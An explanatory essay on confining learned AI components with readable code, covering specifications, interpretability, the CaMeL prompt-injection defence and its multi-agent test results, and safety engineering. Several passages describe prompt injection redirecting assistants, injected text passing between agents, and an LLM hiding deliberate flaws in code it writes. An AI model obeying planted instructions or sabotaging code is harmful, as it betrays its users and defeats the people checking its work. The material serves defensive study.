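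Somebody still has to write the policy correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have valid syntax but often have the wrong meaning. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the ARIA programme funds tools to help people audit them. The world model is one of these assumptions. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a proof certificate shows that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. If the world model of a road leaves out fog, the certificate doesn't cover driving in fog.

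The second premise therefore holds for code short enough to read, and for longer code when someone can state the property that matters. A hundred thousand lines of code without a specification may offer little more assurance than a neural network.

### Flaws that an author hides

These proposals also rely on an LLM that nobody fully trusts to write the readable code. The LLM could hide a deliberate flaw in code that looks harmless. Human programmers can do this, and the Underhanded C Contest gave prizes for it for years. A well-hidden flaw looks like an honest mistake, so ruling out every such flaw is about as hard as ruling out every bug.

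Strict coding rules leave an author fewer places to hide a flaw. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, forbids recursion in its C programs and requires that a tool be able to establish an upper limit on the repetitions of nearly every loop. A proof gives a stronger guarantee because it holds whatever the author intended, but it covers only the properties in the specification. The LLM that writes the code therefore shouldn't also be the only one to write or review the specification.

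Skalse concedes that the LLM must be willing to write code free of flaws that its users can't detect. He thinks this is much easier than making an independent agent trustworthy, because writing a program is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. That seems reasonable for a scheduling rule, but it is less reassuring for a program meant to do the work of a highly capable AI, since the LLM that writes it would presumably have to be highly capable too.

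### Whether interpretability would fail too

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do the job of a company's chief executive. If none could, he argues, then interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks compute, must also fail for a network that does the job. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose researchers could fully explain such a network in terms that people can follow.
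2. The explanation would state how every output follows from the input.
3. Somebody could write those steps down as a program, which would be readable and would do the job.
4. So if no readable program exists, no full explanation exists either.

This holds for full explanations. The program would describe the same steps that the network carries out, so it should run in roughly the same time.

The argument does not extend to partial explanations. Researchers might discover that a network ignores a patient's postcode, or learn to detect when it is about to output a statement it represents as false, even if they can't write a program to replace it. Partial explanations may be enough for safety. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that people need to understand a rule in a readable program only well enough to tell that it isn't doing anything problematic.

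Even where the reply holds, it shows only that neither approach has an advantage over the other. It is a good answer to someone who prefers full interpretability, but it gives no reason to expect that the component directing the rest of the system will be readable.

The same commenter has a better argument for writing new programs. Fully explaining a network produces a readable program, so finding some readable program for the task can't be harder than explaining the network. It may be easier, because a programmer can choose a simpler method. In chess, a coded search with a network that scores positions is easier to understand than a network that picks moves directly. Adding a thousand readable functions for features such as king safety might allow an even smaller network. Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some opaque components, which makes it important to know what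 those components can still do.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-measured attempt to confine a learned component with code. It addresses prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI assistant will read. LLMs can't reliably distinguish planted instructions from their user's.

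Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group's messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m. CaMeL divides the job in this way:

1. A planning LLM sees the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short Python program that fetches the messages, extracts the address and sends the text.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second LLM, which reads the messages and returns a value. This LLM has no access to tools.
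3. The code records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, it can apply a written policy, such as a ban on sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

The messages cannot add a step to the program, because the planning LLM finished writing it before either LLM read them. They can still cause the second LLM to return the wrong address, and only the policies in step 3 protect against that. Both LLMs are learned components, and CaMeL limits only the influence of untrusted data, so a misaligned planning LLM could still write a harmful program.

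Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design on teams of agents, where one agent divides a job among the others. They ran each of five LLMs on 949 cases with planted instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which those instructions succeeded.

| LLM | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
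| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few remaining successes in the middle column all had the same cause. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted data, then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any team of two or more such agents has this weakness if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents are free to build requests from what their tools return.

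The remedy gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The code blocks any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The guarantee for a single agent relied on separating instructions from data, so it extended to a team only once the interface between agents kept the two separate.

The table shows little benefit for the newest models because they resisted nearly all of these cases without CaMeL. CaMeL still isn't redundant, because in larger tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tried. The experiments also used no policies, so they measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well it protects the values that pass through it.

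Foerster and colleagues found that those values matter a lot when an agent operates a screen. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for similar programs that call well-defined tools. A misled perception model can't add a new action, but it can send the program down the wrong branch. The team tried two ways of cross-checking the model's output, and attacks got past both.

Policies are also harder to write for actions on a screen. Code can check the recipient and amount of a payment, but a click at a given point might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there. How well code confines a learned component therefore depends on whether the code can check what the values passed between them mean.

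### Engineering practice for learned parts

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and industrial robots have established procedures for showing that a system is safe. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and serious each one is, add safeguards, write requirements and verify that the system meets them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines how learned components affect this process.

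A learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written specification that every conventional component has, and no set of examples can cover every combination of inputs. The report concludes that current learned components don't meet safety-critical standards, because their training reduces accuracy on rare events to improve it on common ones and can't guarantee consistent performance.

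The recommended practice is to design the rest of the system on the assumption that the learned parts will make mistakes:

- *Scenarios.* Engineers divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set a separate accuracy target for each. A good average then can't hide a dangerous weakness.
- *Uncertainty.* Each learned component reports how sure it is, and engineers check these figures against what actually happens. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down until it can.
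- *Limits on use.* The system detects when it has left the conditions it was designed for and refuses to operate.
- *Independent tests.* A separate team collects its own data to test each component.

Code can handle much of this. A simple rule can slow a car down for an unidentified object, and a satellite position shows whether the car is on a motorway. But detecting fog or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle usually takes another learned component, which also makes errors. The National Academies also point out that engineers can't fully test a detector of unfamiliar objects before the system is used, because they can't collect a representative sample of things nobody has thought of.

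If a car predicts where pedestrians will go with 99% confidence, and that confidence is accurate, it will still be wrong for ten of every thousand pedestrians. The coded rules have to keep those ten safe too, usually by leaving more room than the predictions suggest. The code around a network reduces the risk from its errors, but the safety case still depends on how often they occur.

### Where judgment collects

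A more general objection to the third premise is that the subtasks that are hard to code by hand are often the ones that need judgment. Code would then handle the routine steps, where little could go wrong anyway, and the danger would remain in the learned components.

Drexler proposes limiting what the remainder knows and can do. CaMeL shows that this can work by giving the LLM that reads untrusted messages no power to act. Similarly, the chart reader in the insurance workflow can cause a wrong approval or denial, but it can't email the chart to a stranger. It could still cause a lot of harm. If it never recognised that step therapy had failed, the code would deny the drug to every patient without diabetes. Code can restrict the kinds of harm a learned component can do without making the remaining kinds rare. Past correct decisions wouldn't show that the chart reader is reliable, because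 a network can reach correct decisions with the wrong symbols.

Limits work best when the useful output is small, such as an address or a yes or no. A chief executive's useful output is a strategy, and almost any action a company can take might be part of one. Rules loose enough to allow good strategies would also allow many bad ones. Drexler acknowledges in his report that dividing AI into services mitigates the problem of controlling very general agents but doesn't solve it.

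The third premise is often true for narrow jobs with well-defined actions, and designers can make it more likely to hold by choosing a narrow interface. It is probably false for broad strategic work, where these proposals were most meant to provide protection.

### What the code costs

The fourth premise depends on how much using code lowers performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 multi-step professional tasks without planted instructions. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data across the team lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Better planners seem to lose less performance, probably because they are better at predicting what a program will need.

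Agents that operate a screen lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, measured on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent. With the plan fixed in advance, the model solved 62 of them when the team counted the best of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. Counting the best attempt is fair only when someone can recognise it, and most users wouldn't want to run a task five times.

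A less rigid design can use more tokens. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes Fides, a Microsoft system that also enforces its policies with code. Fides lets the planner choose one action at a time while hiding untrusted content from it. In Foerster's tests, Fides solved about as many tasks as the CaMeL design with five attempts, but its token overhead was roughly 16 times as large because it called the planner again at every step.

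*Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

Competition can make even a modest loss of performance unacceptable. Networks have already replaced Stockfish's readable evaluation and Tesla's code for city driving. Drexler argues in a chapter of his report that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. He may be right, but a company can keep those decisions and still prefer a network for all lower-level tasks.

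The plain-code proposal relies on an international agreement to keep the most powerful learned systems inside laboratories, but it acknowledges that the world doesn't seem to be heading that way. Similarly, ARIA's programme originally assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

In other places, competition favours code, because compiled workflows are much cheaper for companies to run than agents, and proofs are getting cheaper too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with a fleet of AI agents built a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The author concludes that verification now speeds up AI-assisted development instead of slowing it down, but is a formal methods specialist and does not claim that others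 would get the same result.

The fourth premise is therefore strongest where code is already as good as a network and where regulators or customers insist on evidence of safety, and weakest where a network is clearly better and the harm from its mistakes falls on other people.

### A decision procedure for one subtask

A designer can apply the four premises to one subtask at a time. Suppose a company wants an assistant to pay its suppliers' invoices. The assistant has to read the supplier, order number and amount from each invoice, then decide whether to pay.

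1. *State the subtask and the accuracy it needs.* The statement should include the conditions, such as scanned invoices from any supplier. The designer then forecasts whether code will be enough. Deciding whether to pay looks easy to code, while reading the invoices probably needs a model.

2. *Try code within a fixed budget and test it on fresh cases.* If the code is accurate enough, go on to step 3. If it isn't, use a learned component and go to step 4. **Premise 1 stops the procedure here** if the forecast is uncertain and the company can't afford to test it. A learned component behind a fixed interface is then a sensible default, because code can replace it later.

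3. *Decide what anyone could establish about the code.* The payment rule might require an approved supplier, an open order and an amount no larger than the order. Someone can read such a rule in a minute and prove that it never pays more than the order allows. **Premise 2 stops the procedure here** if the code is too long to read and nobody can state a property worth proving. Code then has no clear safety advantage, and the designer can choose on accuracy and cost.

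4. *Assume that every learned component returns the worst value its interface allows.* Suppose the order is for £5,000 and the invoice is for £4,200. The worst misreading of the amount overpays by £800, and the money goes to a supplier the company knows. If the same thing happened on 500 invoices a month, the company would overpay by £400,000, so it might add a monthly limit or have a clerk check a sample. **Premise 3 stops the procedure here** if the worst outcome is still intolerable after such changes. The company should then leave the decision to a person or not automate it.

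5. *Compare the result with the best system that lacks these limits.* If the rules hold back 6% of the 500 invoices and a clerk needs five minutes for each, they cost two and a half hours of work a month. **Premise 4 stops the procedure here** if the builders or users won't accept the loss. Few companies would refuse two and a half hours' work to avoid that risk. A delivery firm whose cautious vehicles arrive later than its rivals' might well remove the limits, unless a regulator required every firm to keep them.
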